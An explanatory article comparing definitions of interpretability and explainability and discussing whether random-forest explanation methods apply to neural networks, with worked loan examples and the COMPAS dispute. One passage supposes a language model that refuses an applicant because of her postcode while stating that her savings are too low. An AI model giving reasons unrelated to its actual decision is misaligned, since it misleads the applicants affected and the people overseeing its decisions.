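# Interpreting Black-Box Models: Interpretability, Explainability, and Whether Random Forest Methods Transfer to Neural Networks

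## Random forests, neural networks and what makes a model a black box

Interpretability is the extent to which a person can understand how a machine-learning model arrives at its outputs, though researchers dispute the exact definition. It matters wherever banks, hospitals or courts rely on black boxes, which are models that nobody can follow from input to output. Random forests and neural networks are both black boxes, for somewhat different reasons. A random forest is a large collection of decision trees, each a flow chart of simple questions. A neural network is a long chain of weighted sums whose numbers mean little individually.

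Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *A survey and taxonomy of methods interpreting random forest models*, found 59 papers from 2001 to 2021 that propose ways of interpreting a random forest. They note that most general reviews of explanation methods concentrate on neural networks. How far methods for one kind of model can be adapted to the other depends on how each is built.

### From one tree to a forest

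A trained model is a function that turns a list of features into a prediction. Features are the recorded facts about a case, such as a loan applicant's income and savings. The prediction is either a category (will repay, will not repay) or a number. Wright, Burk and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology*, reserve the word "model" for this function and call the algorithm that finds it the "learner". The learner uses training data, meaning cases with known outcomes, to look for a function with a small loss, a measure of the gap between predictions and outcomes. This distinction is useful for random forests because the learner is easy to describe but produces a model that is hard to describe.

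A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions about single features. For example, a lender might have records of ten past borrowers, six of whom repaid. The Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, equals one minus the sum of the squared class shares, which here is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. A question about savings might split the borrowers into two groups of five, where all five with high savings repaid but only one of the others did. The new groups have impurities of 0 and 1 − 0.2² − 0.8² = 0.32, which average to 0.16, so the split reduces impurity by 0.32. The training algorithm computes this reduction for every feature and cut-off, keeps the best split, and repeats the search inside each new group until it meets a stopping rule. The final groups are called leaves, and every case in a leaf receives the same prediction, which is the majority class or, if the target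 is a number, the mean outcome.

The path from the top of a decision tree to a leaf is an explicit rule that a person can check. But trees are unstable. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, reported that removing a random 2–3% of the training cases could produce quite a different tree with almost the same error on new data. A random forest, as Breiman (2001) set out in *Random Forests*, cancels much of this variation by averaging many trees.

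The learner first draws a bootstrap sample by picking cases at random with replacement until it has as many as the original data, so some cases appear several times and others not at all. It then grows a tree on that sample. At each split, instead of searching all the features as usual, it picks a few at random and finds the best question among those. It grows the tree to full depth without pruning, then repeats the process with a fresh sample, typically some hundreds of times. The forest predicts a category by a vote among its trees and a number by averaging their predictions.

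Choosing features at random often hides the best split, but it makes the trees less correlated, which lowers the variance of their average. Wright and colleagues give a formula for this variance. If each tree's prediction has variance σ² and any two trees have correlation ρ, the average of B trees has variance ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B. Adding trees shrinks only the second term. With 500 trees, about 60% of a single tree's variance remains if the correlation is 0.6, and about 20% if it is 0.2. Trees grown on bootstrap samples alone tend to resemble one another because one strong feature ends up at the top of nearly all of them. Hiding that feature from some splits makes the trees differ. Typical settings offer each split about a third of the features, or the square root of their number, but Breiman found that even a single random feature per split gave good accuracy.

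Each tree leaves out a little over a third of the cases, because the chance that a given case is missing from all n draws is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 0.37 for large n. These out-of-bag cases serve as a built-in test set. To estimate the forest's error, one collects votes on each case from only the trees whose samples did not contain it and compares the result with the true outcome. Breiman cites evidence that this estimate is as accurate as one from a separate test set of the same size as the training data.

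The gain in accuracy from using a random forest instead of a single tree varies considerably. In Breiman's comparison, the error fell from 12.4% to 3.4% on a letter-recognition task but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on a diabetes data set.

Gradient boosting also combines trees, but it grows them one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. The trees are usually shallow, and the prediction is a weighted sum of their outputs.

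### Neural networks

A neural network is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. With that function, a unit with weights 0.8 and −0.5 and constant 0.1 outputs 0.4 when both inputs are 1. The first layer takes the features as inputs, each later layer takes the previous layer's outputs, and the last layer gives the prediction. Even a small network with 100 features and two layers of 100 units has about 20,000 weights.

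Training usually starts from small random weights. The training algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. The final weights can depend on the initial ones. Breiman trained a small network 100 times on simple data with three features, changing only the initial weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

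### Two senses of "black box"

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any person to understand or if its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, appears to be a black box only because it is secret. According to Rudin, its documentation indicates that people could understand the model if the company published it.

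Secrecy and complexity call for different remedies. Publishing COMPAS would reveal how it works, but publication doesn't help an analyst understand a random forest when every split is already on their own computer. The analyst who has a complicated model knows which features it uses and can run it on any input, whereas an outsider may not be able to query a secret model at all. Some models are both secret and complicated. Rudin points out that customers could reverse-engineer a secret model if it were very simple, so its owner has a commercial incentive to complicate it.

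### Why a forest is hard to follow

Forests belong in the first category, even though a patient reader can follow the algebra and sampling behind them. Haddouchi and Berrado argue that the procedure for building a forest is intelligible, but the number and depth of the trees make the finished model a black box. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates whether a person can understand the training algorithm, the individual parts, and the model as a whole. A forest's training algorithm and individual trees are fairly easy to understand, but the whole model is much harder to understand.

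Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. In a forest of 100 trees with paths ten questions long, a loan applicant's case passes through 1,000 questions, and the trees might vote 63 to 37. Each answer is easy to understand, but the 63 trees may have used different features and different cut-offs, so their paths do not provide a reason that anyone could give the applicant. The paths also do not show what would happen if her income were higher, because some trees might switch one way and some the other.

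Writing out the entire model is no better. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) counts 32,000 rules in a boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six levels deep, with one rule for each of the 64 leaves of every tree. The unpruned trees of a forest often go deeper. People put up with this complexity because the predictions are more accurate. On a social survey in the same paper, the ensemble explained 55% of the variation in the outcome among new cases, compared with 28% for a small readable tree.

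The claim also has a mathematical version. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how much computation it takes to answer certain questions about a prediction, such as whether a given set of features is sufficient. A set is sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the same prediction whatever values the others take. A computer can check this quickly for a single tree. For an ensemble of trees the problem is coNP-complete, so no algorithm solves every instance efficiently unless P = NP. The problem remains hard even when each tree has constant size, but it can be solved efficiently when there are only a few trees. This suggests that the difficulty comes more from combining many trees than from the complexity of each.

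These are worst-case results, and a particular forest may be much easier to analyse. They also describe how much computation it takes to explain a model, not how well a person understands it. Still, they fit the informal picture. By contrast, Bassan and colleagues find no comparable gap between one neural network and an ensemble of networks, because a single network is already computationally hard to explain.

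Lipton warns against treating trees as inherently readable, because a very deep tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Each node in a tree corresponds to a plain description, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150", while a weight deep inside a network has no such translation. But a person can follow any one path through a full-grown tree with a thousand leaves without having much grasp of the whole.

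### Kinds of explanation

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for analysing tissue images, sorts the methods that people use on such models along three axes.

Explanations differ in scope, stage and type of method. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as a single refused loan, while a global explanation describes the model's behaviour over a whole population. An explanation is intrinsic if it is part of the model's own computation, like the path through a single decision tree, and post hoc if a separate procedure produces it after training. A model-specific method uses the internal parts of one kind of model, such as a neural network's gradients, while a model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs.

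Two ways of summarising a forest as a single tree illustrate these labels. An analyst can train a small tree to imitate the forest's predictions, which is post hoc, global and model-agnostic, because the same method works with any model's predictions. Or the analyst can assemble a "representative tree" from split rules that occur in the forest, as *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (2026) describes. This is also post hoc and global, but it is model-specific because a neural network has no split rules to collect.

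Innani and colleagues describe the axes as independent. This is mostly right, but a method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs can hardly produce an explanation that is part of the model's own computation.

### The twin-feature example

Some difficulties in interpreting a model don't depend on its size, as a small example shows. A lender records two features for each past borrower. Feature x1 is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, and x2 is 1 for high savings and 0 otherwise. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the two always agree in the data. The outcome y is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 otherwise, and it always equals both features. To predict y, model A outputs x1, model B outputs x2, and model C outputs their average, (x1 + x2)/2.

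| x1 (high income) | x2 (high savings) | In the data | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | half of cases, y = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | half of cases, y = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | never | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | never | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three models have zero error on the data and are easy to read. They give different predictions only for applicants with a high income and low savings, or the reverse. The lender has never seen such an applicant, so no amount of data of the same kind would show which model is right about them.

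Ordinary learning algorithms produce each of these models. The variables x1 and x2 separate the borrowers equally well, so a single tree can split on either one. It stops after that split because both leaves are pure. The result is A or B, depending on how the software breaks ties.

In a forest that offers one random feature per split, each tree gets x1 or x2 at its first split with equal probability, and so each tree is a copy of A or of B. Breiman made the same observation about two identical variables: a forest picks each about equally often. The average over the trees therefore tends towards C as their number grows. With 100 trees, the forest's output for the applicant with high income and low savings will usually lie between 0.4 and 0.6. (If the software reports only the majority verdict, it returns 1 or 0 according to which kind of tree happens to be more numerous.)

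A single linear unit, the simplest piece of a neural network, reaches C in a different way. It predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2 and is trained on squared error, with both weights starting at zero. Because the two features are identical in the data, the weights always have the same gradient and change by the same amount. With a step size of 0.2, both go from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.32, then to 0.392, and they settle at 0.5. But any pair of weights that sums to 1 fits the data perfectly. This is an extreme case of Rudin's point that very different linear models can perform equally well when features are correlated. If training starts at w1 = 0.6 and w2 = 0, the weights end at 0.8 and 0.2.

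## What interpretability and explainability mean

Models A, B and C from the twin-feature example are interpretable by almost any standard, since each fits into one line of arithmetic. People disagree more about larger models, partly because the terms have no agreed definition. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers kept making claims about models' interpretability without defining it, and concluded that the term covers several distinct ideas. A decade later, researchers and standards bodies use "interpretability" and "explainability" in at least six ways, two of which are nearly the reverse of each other.

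### Six ways of using the words

Many reviews treat "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms. Haddouchi and Berrado define both as the degree to which a person can understand the structure of a model's decisions, and remark that machine-learning researchers seem to prefer "interpretability". Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe a difference but then use the terms "loosely and interchangeably", as is common practice. On their account, a person can grasp how an interpretable model makes predictions from its architecture, as with a small decision tree. An explainable model, or a surrogate trained to imitate it, can supply explicit descriptions of what informs its decisions, such as logical rules.

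Using a single notion of interpretability makes some disagreements hard to diagnose. *A Systematic Literature Review of Explainable AI for Software Engineering* (2023) lists random forests among the inherently interpretable models, alongside linear regression and single trees, while Haddouchi and Berrado call a finished forest a black box. Both descriptions make sense if the first refers to the individual trees and the second to the whole forest, but the word "interpretable" alone doesn't show which is meant.

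Rudin distinguishes interpretable models from explanations of black boxes. The designers of an interpretable model constrain its form so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. For example, a lender might insist that the predicted risk never falls as an applicant's debts rise. An explanation, in the sense Rudin finds most common, is a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. A loan officer who reads an explanation is therefore reading a different model from the one that makes the decision. Rudin's case for replacing black boxes in high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining them, starts from this difference.

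Rudin doesn't think interpretability can have an all-purpose definition. Using few features makes models of tabular data easier to interpret, because people can handle only about seven items at once, but this doesn't help in every domain. Interpretability also comes in degrees. With some models, a person can see how all the variables work together, while with others the only guarantee is that the prediction rises when a certain variable rises.

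*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey by Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, makes a similar but looser distinction. As summarised in *NEWRON* (2021), interpretability is a passive feature of a model, meaning how well a person can understand its workings. Explainability is an active feature that covers anything someone does to clarify those workings, whether or not it involves a second model.

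In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) draw another distinction, between a model's structure and its scientific content. Interpretability is the ability to understand, at least approximately, how a model gets from inputs to outputs. Explainability is the ability to connect that understanding with existing knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, because its form stays the same. The formulas that astronomers fit to the density of dark matter halos are interpretable but not fully explainable, because astronomers know how each parameter changes the curve but not why the curve has that shape.

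If a decision tree for loan applications splits on whether an applicant's savings would cover three months of repayments, a banker can read the split and see why it might matter. The banker could just as easily read a split on the last digit of the account number, but would see no reason for it to matter. Gambhir and colleagues hold that the reverse, explainable but not interpretable, generally doesn't exist, because one has to identify some component or behaviour of the model before relating it to anything.

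The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the words almost the other way round. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework that NIST is now revising, defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms underlying a system's operation, and interpretability as the meaning of its output in the context of the system's purpose. Explainability concerns how the system made a decision, while interpretability concerns why it made the decision and what the decision means to the user.

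Broniatowski (2021) argues for this usage more fully in *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. The argument draws on psychological research suggesting that people form two mental representations in parallel, a detailed one and a simple "gist" that they use to decide. For example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software has detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic. Explanations in this sense mostly help engineers fix something, while interpretations help people decide how to act. People also differ in how much detail they want, so Broniatowski recommends tailoring the output to the user.

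Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, defines both terms by what people do. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an outcome understandable. An analyst at the bank interprets the model and then explains a refusal to the applicant, who has to interpret the explanation. Data, models and explanations can therefore be more or less interpretable. A letter listing twelve coefficients may be an accurate explanation that the applicant cannot interpret. Under these definitions, even when the model is transparent, the applicant has no explanation until somebody communicates the result.

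The international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "explainability" for the whole field in their technical specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), because the specification is meant to help organisations comply with regulations that use either "explainability" or "interpretability". It defines a system as explainable if a particular group of people can understand why it behaves as it does, so a system can be explainable to its engineers but not to its users.

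### How people in the field use them

In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues asked 15 people who work on explaining language-processing models whether they distinguish "interpretability" from "explainability". Ten worked in industry and five at universities. Seven of the 15 said the words are interchangeable.

However, the interviewees gave more similar definitions than this suggests. Ten of the 15 said that explainability concerns a model's output or decision, regardless of what happens inside the model. Ten also said that interpretability concerns the model itself, including its inner workings. At least two of the seven who called the words interchangeable must have given the first definition, and at least two the second. Even those seven tended to see explainability as the broader term and interpretability as the more technical one.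 The industry interviewees used simpler and more consistent terminology than the academics.

The sample is small and comes from one field, and most of the 94 experts the researchers contacted did not take part, so the proportions are weak evidence about practitioners in general. Most of the 15 used "interpretability" much as Gambhir and colleagues do. The majority usage contradicts NIST's definitions, so a company that followed those definitions could easily confuse its own engineers.

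### Three kinds of transparency

To clarify the term, Lipton divides interpretability into two parts. Transparency concerns how a model works. Post hoc interpretability concerns what else people can learn from a model after training, for instance from pictures, verbal explanations or similar cases. Lipton further divides transparency into three kinds.

A model has **simulatability** if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. "Reasonable" is subjective, but Lipton argues that human capacity is so limited that the ambiguity might span only several orders of magnitude. For trees, one can measure either the size of the model or the work needed for a prediction. A balanced tree 20 levels deep has about a million leaves, but each prediction requires answering only 20 questions. Researchers who want simulatable trees usually limit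 the depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does in comparing interpretable models.

**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. This rules out even small models if their inputs are anonymous or heavily engineered. A weight can also seem easier to interpret than it is, because its meaning depends on the other features in the model. Lipton notes that the association between vaccination and flu risk in a linear model may be positive or negative, depending on whether the other features include signs of old age, infancy or immunodeficiency. In the twin-feature example, the linear unit can end up with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 or of 0.8 and 0.2, depending on where training starts, so the second pair doesn't show that income matters four times as much as savings for the borrowers.

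**Algorithmic transparency** concerns the learning algorithm. Lipton's example is a linear model, for which one can prove that training converges to a unique solution, while nobody could give such a guarantee for deep networks. However, the linear model's solution is not unique when two features always agree, as in the twin-feature data.

Later authors have changed what this third kind means. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) applies it to the procedure a model uses to generate its output. Its example is a classifier that finds the most similar known case and copies that case's class. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* likewise defines it by whether people can scrutinize the mathematical process from input to output. A neural network with published weights would seem to qualify under that wording, since anyone can inspect each multiplication and sum. It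 fails under Lipton's definition, which requires that people understand the training.

The survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also nests the three kinds, so that a simulatable model is automatically decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton's definitions don't imply this. Suppose a three-level tree uses tests such as whether "component 17" exceeds 0.4, where component 17 is a statistical mixture of 60 account records. A clerk could run the tree by hand without knowing what any of its tests meant, so it would be simulatable but not decomposable. If the lender had bought the tree from a consultant who never said how it was made, it wouldn't be algorithmically transparent to the lender either.

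These distinctions undermine the simple ranking of linear models as most interpretable and neural networks as least. Lipton observes that a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match a network's accuracy, and it then loses decomposability. The network works on nearly raw data, whose features are meaningful, but its training is poorly understood. People have none of the three kinds of transparency. Doctors and loan officers can give reasons for their decisions, but this is post hoc interpretability, and the process that produces the reasons may differ from the one that produced the decision. Lipton advises that any claim about interpretability should state which definition it uses.

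### Understanding as the ability to predict

Most of these definitions rely on a person "understanding" a model, which is hard to observe. Others define interpretability by a user's success at a task instead. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) paraphrase a suggestion by the computer scientist Tim Miller and several others that a method is interpretable if a user can correctly and efficiently predict its results. Barbiero and colleagues object that such definitions give no guidance on how to design an interpretable model, and they propose a formal version.

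Their definition involves a model m, a person whose reasoning is a function h, and a translation τ from the model's symbols into the person's terms. There are two ways to get from a case to a conclusion in human terms. One can run the model and translate its output, or translate the input and let the person work out the answer. The model is interpretable to that person if both routes always lead to the same place:

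τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x.

Barbiero and colleagues call this condition inference equivariance. In the twin-feature example, τ might turn x1 = 1 into "high income", x2 = 1 into "high savings" and an output of 1 into "will repay". Suppose a loan officer believes that people with high incomes repay and others don't. Model A outputs x1, so the officer's answer matches the model's on all four combinations of features. Model B outputs x2, so the officer's answer matches only when the two features agree. Model A is fully interpretable to this officer and model B only partly. The reverse is true for an officer who goes by savings.

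Interpretability under this definition thus depends on the person and comes in degrees. The definition also has the odd consequence that every function is interpretable in principle, because some possible h and τ will always match it. Barbiero and colleagues accept this, but add that a given user may still find the function hard to understand.

The condition is hard to check because agreement on the training cases is not enough. The officer predicts model B perfectly for every borrower the lender has ever seen, yet model B fails the condition. A guarantee requires checking every possible input, and D yes-or-no features give 2ᴰ of them. Ten features give 1,024 combinations. Twenty give about a million, which would take an officer answering one per second about 12 days without a break. A hundred give about 10³⁰, which would take a computer checking a billion per second about 40 trillion years.

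Barbiero and colleagues therefore look for a smaller set of variables, called concepts. Once the concepts are known, the remaining features must add no information about the output. If five yes-or-no concepts can replace 100 features, there are only 32 combinations to check. The translation must also be sound, meaning that the translated word applies to the same objects as the original. For example, "red" can be soundly translated into Latin as "rubrum" but not as "unum", which means "one". Barbiero and colleagues prove that the check takes fewer steps than the full table exactly when both requirements hold.

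The twin-feature example shows a danger of this shortcut. If an analyst measures information on the lender's data, savings add nothing once income is known, because the two always agree. The analyst would then treat income as the only concept, which cuts the table from four rows to two. But the missing rows are the only ones where models A, B and C differ. The officer who goes by income would pass the reduced test on model B, which ignores income. This cannot happen with a model that computes its output from the concepts alone, the kind of design Barbiero and colleagues recommend. For a model already trained another way, whether the shortcut works depends on which cases the data contain.

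### Five cases

The differences between the usages are easier to see when they apply to the same cases. Suppose that a loan officer wants to understand how a system decides on applications, and that the system is one of the following:

- a decision tree with three levels, and so at most seven questions and eight leaves;
- a forest of 500 trees, printed in full;
- the same three-level tree, but kept secret by a vendor who returns only its predictions;
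- a neural network, with a small tree beside it that someone has trained to imitate its outputs;
- a vendor's language model that returns a decision and a paragraph of reasons.

Gambhir and colleagues rate shallow trees, tree ensembles, inaccessible models and proprietary language models. Zhong discusses generated reasons and models that imitate other models. The other verdicts come from applying each definition to the case.

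| Case | Rudin | Gambhir and colleagues | NIST | Zhong | ISO/IEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-level tree | Interpretable | Interpretable, and explainable if the splits make sense to a banker | Explainable; interpretable if the officer knows what the output means for lending | Interpretable, but someone must still communicate the result | Explainable |
| Printed forest | Black box | Somewhat interpretable | Explainable to an engineer at best; the output may be interpretable | Interpretable for narrow questions about its parts | Not explainable to the officer |
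| Secret tree | Black box | Neither | Not explainable to the officer; the output may be interpretable | Interpretable to the vendor, who could explain a result | Not explainable unless the vendor gives reasons |
| Network with imitating tree | Black box with a separate explanation | Barely interpretable; the tree helps after the fact | The tree describes outputs more than mechanism | Post hoc interpretability | Explainable if the tree conveys the reasons |
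| Language model with reasons | Black box | Neither | The reasons may convey meaning, but not mechanism | Unresolved if nobody can trace the reasons | Possibly explainable |

The three-level tree is easy to classify as interpretable. Opinions differ on the printed forest because, in Lipton's terms, it is decomposable but not simulatable. At ten questions per tree and two seconds per question, the officer would need almost three hours for a single applicant. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* makes the same point about large collections of simple rules. Gambhir and colleagues judge tree ensembles more favorably, on the grounds that their design shows how each input affects the output. This is true of any one tree, but those effects are hard for a reader to trace through the whole forest.

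The secret tree is identical to the first tree, so the two would be equally interpretable under a definition based only on a model's structure. Gambhir and colleagues describe interpretability as primarily a matter of a model's form, but also hold that nobody can interpret an inaccessible model, however simple it is. These statements are consistent only if interpretability depends partly on the relation between the model and a particular person. A March 2025 draft of TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) addresses the problem by splitting the term "black box" into "closed box" and "opaque box". People can obtain only the outputs of a closed box. An opaque box does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form. The secret tree is only closed, and the printed forest is only opaque. This corresponds closely to Rudin's distinction between secret and complicated models, and it avoids calling a model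 uninterpretable when a contract is what prevents people from inspecting it.

The officer can understand the imitating tree completely without understanding the network, so the verdict depends on which object one is judging. Rudin's usage keeps the tree and the network separate. The ISO/IEC definition applies to the whole system, so adding a tree can make the system explainable even though the network is as opaque as before.

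Language models are the hardest case because the reasons they give are easy to read but may not describe how they reached their answers. Lipton discusses an earlier system in which one model chose actions and another learned to produce verbal explanations like those human players had given. These explanations might be plausible without describing how the system made its choices. Zhong's framework records where each claim in an explanation came from. If nobody can trace a generated rationale, the framework marks it as unresolved instead of counting it as an explanation.

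The ISO/IEC draft distinguishes a rationale, the information on which a system actually based its decision, from a justification, which is information that would be sufficient for choosing that decision, whether or not it had any effect. If a language model refuses an applicant because of her postcode but produces the sentence "her savings are too low", that sentence may be a justification but is not a rationale. The draft allows either to be the basis of an explanation, so the model could count as explainable even if its stated reasons had nothing to do with its decision.

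### Which disagreements are only about words

A disagreement is verbal if it disappears when both sides stop using the disputed word and describe the case instead. Much of the conflict between NIST and Gambhir and colleagues is verbal in this sense. Both would agree that the officer can see how the three-level tree arrives at a refusal, which NIST calls explainability and Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability. Their other terms do not match exactly, since NIST is concerned with what an output means for the user's purposes and Gambhir and colleagues with how a model relates to scientific knowledge, but one can care about both without contradiction.

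Differences in definition can still lead to costly contract disputes. Suppose a bank's contract requires an "interpretable" model. A vendor who follows NIST's definition could argue that a secret model with clearly documented outputs qualifies, while a bank that follows Rudin's would expect to be able to read the model itself.

AI safety researchers add to the confusion because they usually use "interpretability" to mean studying a neural network's internals after training, a field also known as mechanistic interpretability. Gambhir and colleagues describe it as analysing a model's computations in terms of basic mathematical processes, algorithms or circuits. This is nearly the reverse of Rudin's use, because researchers are studying a black box post hoc. But it also differs from what Rudin calls explanation, since they examine the network's own computations instead of fitting a second model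 to its outputs. In Zhong's framework, too, reading a rule, leaf or circuit that the model actually uses counts as interpreting the model, while fitting a surrogate counts as post hoc analysis.

A writer can avoid most of these collisions by using "interpretability" as the umbrella word, "interpretable model" for a model that a person can read directly, and "post hoc explanation" for an account that a separate procedure produces after training. The study of a network's internals then counts as interpretability even if the network is not an interpretable model.

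Researchers disagree about whether a person can know what a model's output means without knowing how the model works. Zhong finds authors who take interpretability to be a prerequisite for explainability, and others who think that explainable models are interpretable by default but not the reverse. This disagreement is only partly about words. Broniatowski's driver knows what to do about the warning light without knowing anything about fuel flow, which suggests that a person can understand an output without knowing what produced it. Gambhir and colleagues would reply that some interpretation has already taken place. They discuss a fast imitation of a physical simulation. The imitation's inner workings are opaque, but scientists can still explain it if they know where it is valid and how it fails. They count testing its responses as partial interpretation. On that view, the driver's experience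 that the light comes on before breakdowns would also count, and the remaining dispute is about how much a person needs to know before relying on an output. That depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A driver who visits the mechanic needlessly loses an afternoon, but a lender who trusts an output outside the conditions that anyone has tested could refuse many good applicants before noticing.

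The other substantive question is whether an account of a decision has to report what the model used. Suppose model A refuses an applicant with a low income and low savings, and the bank tells her it was because of her savings. This reason fits the bank's records, in which every past borrower with low savings failed to repay. It would also satisfy the draft's definition of a justification. But model A does not use savings, so if she saved for two years while her income stayed the same, it would refuse her again.

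## Whether an explained black box can replace an interpretable model

The bank that blamed a refusal on savings could have avoided its mistake by reading model A, which ignores savings. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions organisations should use a model that people can read, and not a black box with a post hoc explanation. The argument has four premises:

1. If an explanation differs from the model anywhere, it is wrong there.
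2. If it never differs, it amounts to the model itself, and nobody needs the black box.
3. High-stakes decisions call for reasons that are true of the model.
4. On data with meaningful features, an interpretable model is often about as accurate as a black box.

Every explanation is then either partly wrong or a replacement for the model, and using an interpretable model instead avoids this problem with little loss of accuracy. In Rudin's illustration, an explanation that agrees with a black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. Someone who can't tell which 10% is wrong has reason to distrust every explanation. An explanation that "never differs" from the model must also match it on every possible input. Model B, for example, would be a faulty account of model A even though the two agree on all the lender's records.

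### The COMPAS dispute

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a secret score for predicting rearrest. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that depended on race, then claimed that COMPAS itself depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear, and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history.

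A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a secret score depends only on age, with 8 points at age 20 and 2 points at ages 30 and 40. In the data, half the defendants in group 1 are 20 and half are 40, while everyone in group 0 is 30. An analyst who fits a linear model gets

score = 2 + 3 × group − 0.3 × (age − 30).

This formula reproduces every score in the data exactly. The analyst would conclude that belonging to group 1 adds three points at any given age, although the score doesn't use group membership. The formula needs the group term only because a straight line cannot follow the real effect of age.

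The score may still be unfair. Its average is 5 in group 1 and 2 in group 0, and a court might object to that difference whatever its cause. But the linear model cannot show which features the score uses, and neither could ProPublica's model.

Rudin compares COMPAS with a three-rule model that the CORELS algorithm found in data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its true and false positive rates are similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error in 130 is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to consider. Anyone can see which factors the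 three rules omit, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS omits this one.

The case is limited evidence about forests and networks. COMPAS appears to be secret but not complicated, so its owner could settle the dispute by publishing it. Experts also designed it by hand, so it isn't a machine-learning model. Matching it therefore doesn't show that three rules can match a boosted ensemble, though Rudin cites other studies in which interpretable and standard methods predicted rearrest about equally well.

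### Exact answers to narrow questions

Many explanations answer only one question about a model. The claim that a perfect explanation would replace the model assumes instead that an explanation imitates the whole model. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The bank can check this by running the model again with the lower debt. Even if the statement is completely accurate, nobody could use it to decide on other applications.

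*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) mentions another case, TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes Shapley attributions exactly and efficiently for random forests and boosted trees. These attributions divide a prediction among the features. However, the values are exact only under TreeSHAP's own definition. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, points out that this definition differs from the original method's and can give a non-zero share to a feature with no influence on the prediction.

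Rudin replies that a correct explanation may leave out too much to be useful. A saliency map highlights the pixels that matter to an image classifier, but the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look essentially the same. The advice about debt is also incomplete, because the lender doesn't know which change would be easiest for a given applicant. One might find it easier to pay off $5,000 and increase her savings by half, another to find a job that pays $500 more a week.

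This reply is about whether explanations are useful, not whether they are true, so it doesn't rescue the claim that every explanation is either wrong or a replacement for the model. Rudin accepts short, exact explanations of large models that have the right form. For example, a lender might refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as having both a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent accounts. An applicant who meets that condition needs to see only that one. A random forest's predictions also have sufficient reasons, but finding them is coNP-complete in general, so a lender using a forest may have no practical way to find one.

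### Approximations with a known error

Engineers use Newton's mechanics although it fails near the speed of light, because they know how large the error is at ordinary speeds. A post hoc explanation might likewise be acceptable if its error is known. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, propose a way to measure that error. They read each feature's effect off the explanation, add up the effects, fitting only the overall level, and test how well the sum reproduces the model's output on unseen cases.

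Selbæk and Hammer applied this to four families of models on 13 real and 9 synthetic data sets. In the classification tests, they report an AUC of 0.917 for the black box, 0.895 for a predictor rebuilt from Shapley attributions, and 0.900 for an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each feature. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) They conclude that their results are some evidence against Rudin's view.

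The same numbers can support the opposite conclusion. The rebuilt curves that a reader relies on predict slightly less accurately than the additive model, and they don't make the decisions. The case for keeping the black box rests on the difference between 0.917 and 0.900, and how much that difference matters depends on the decision.

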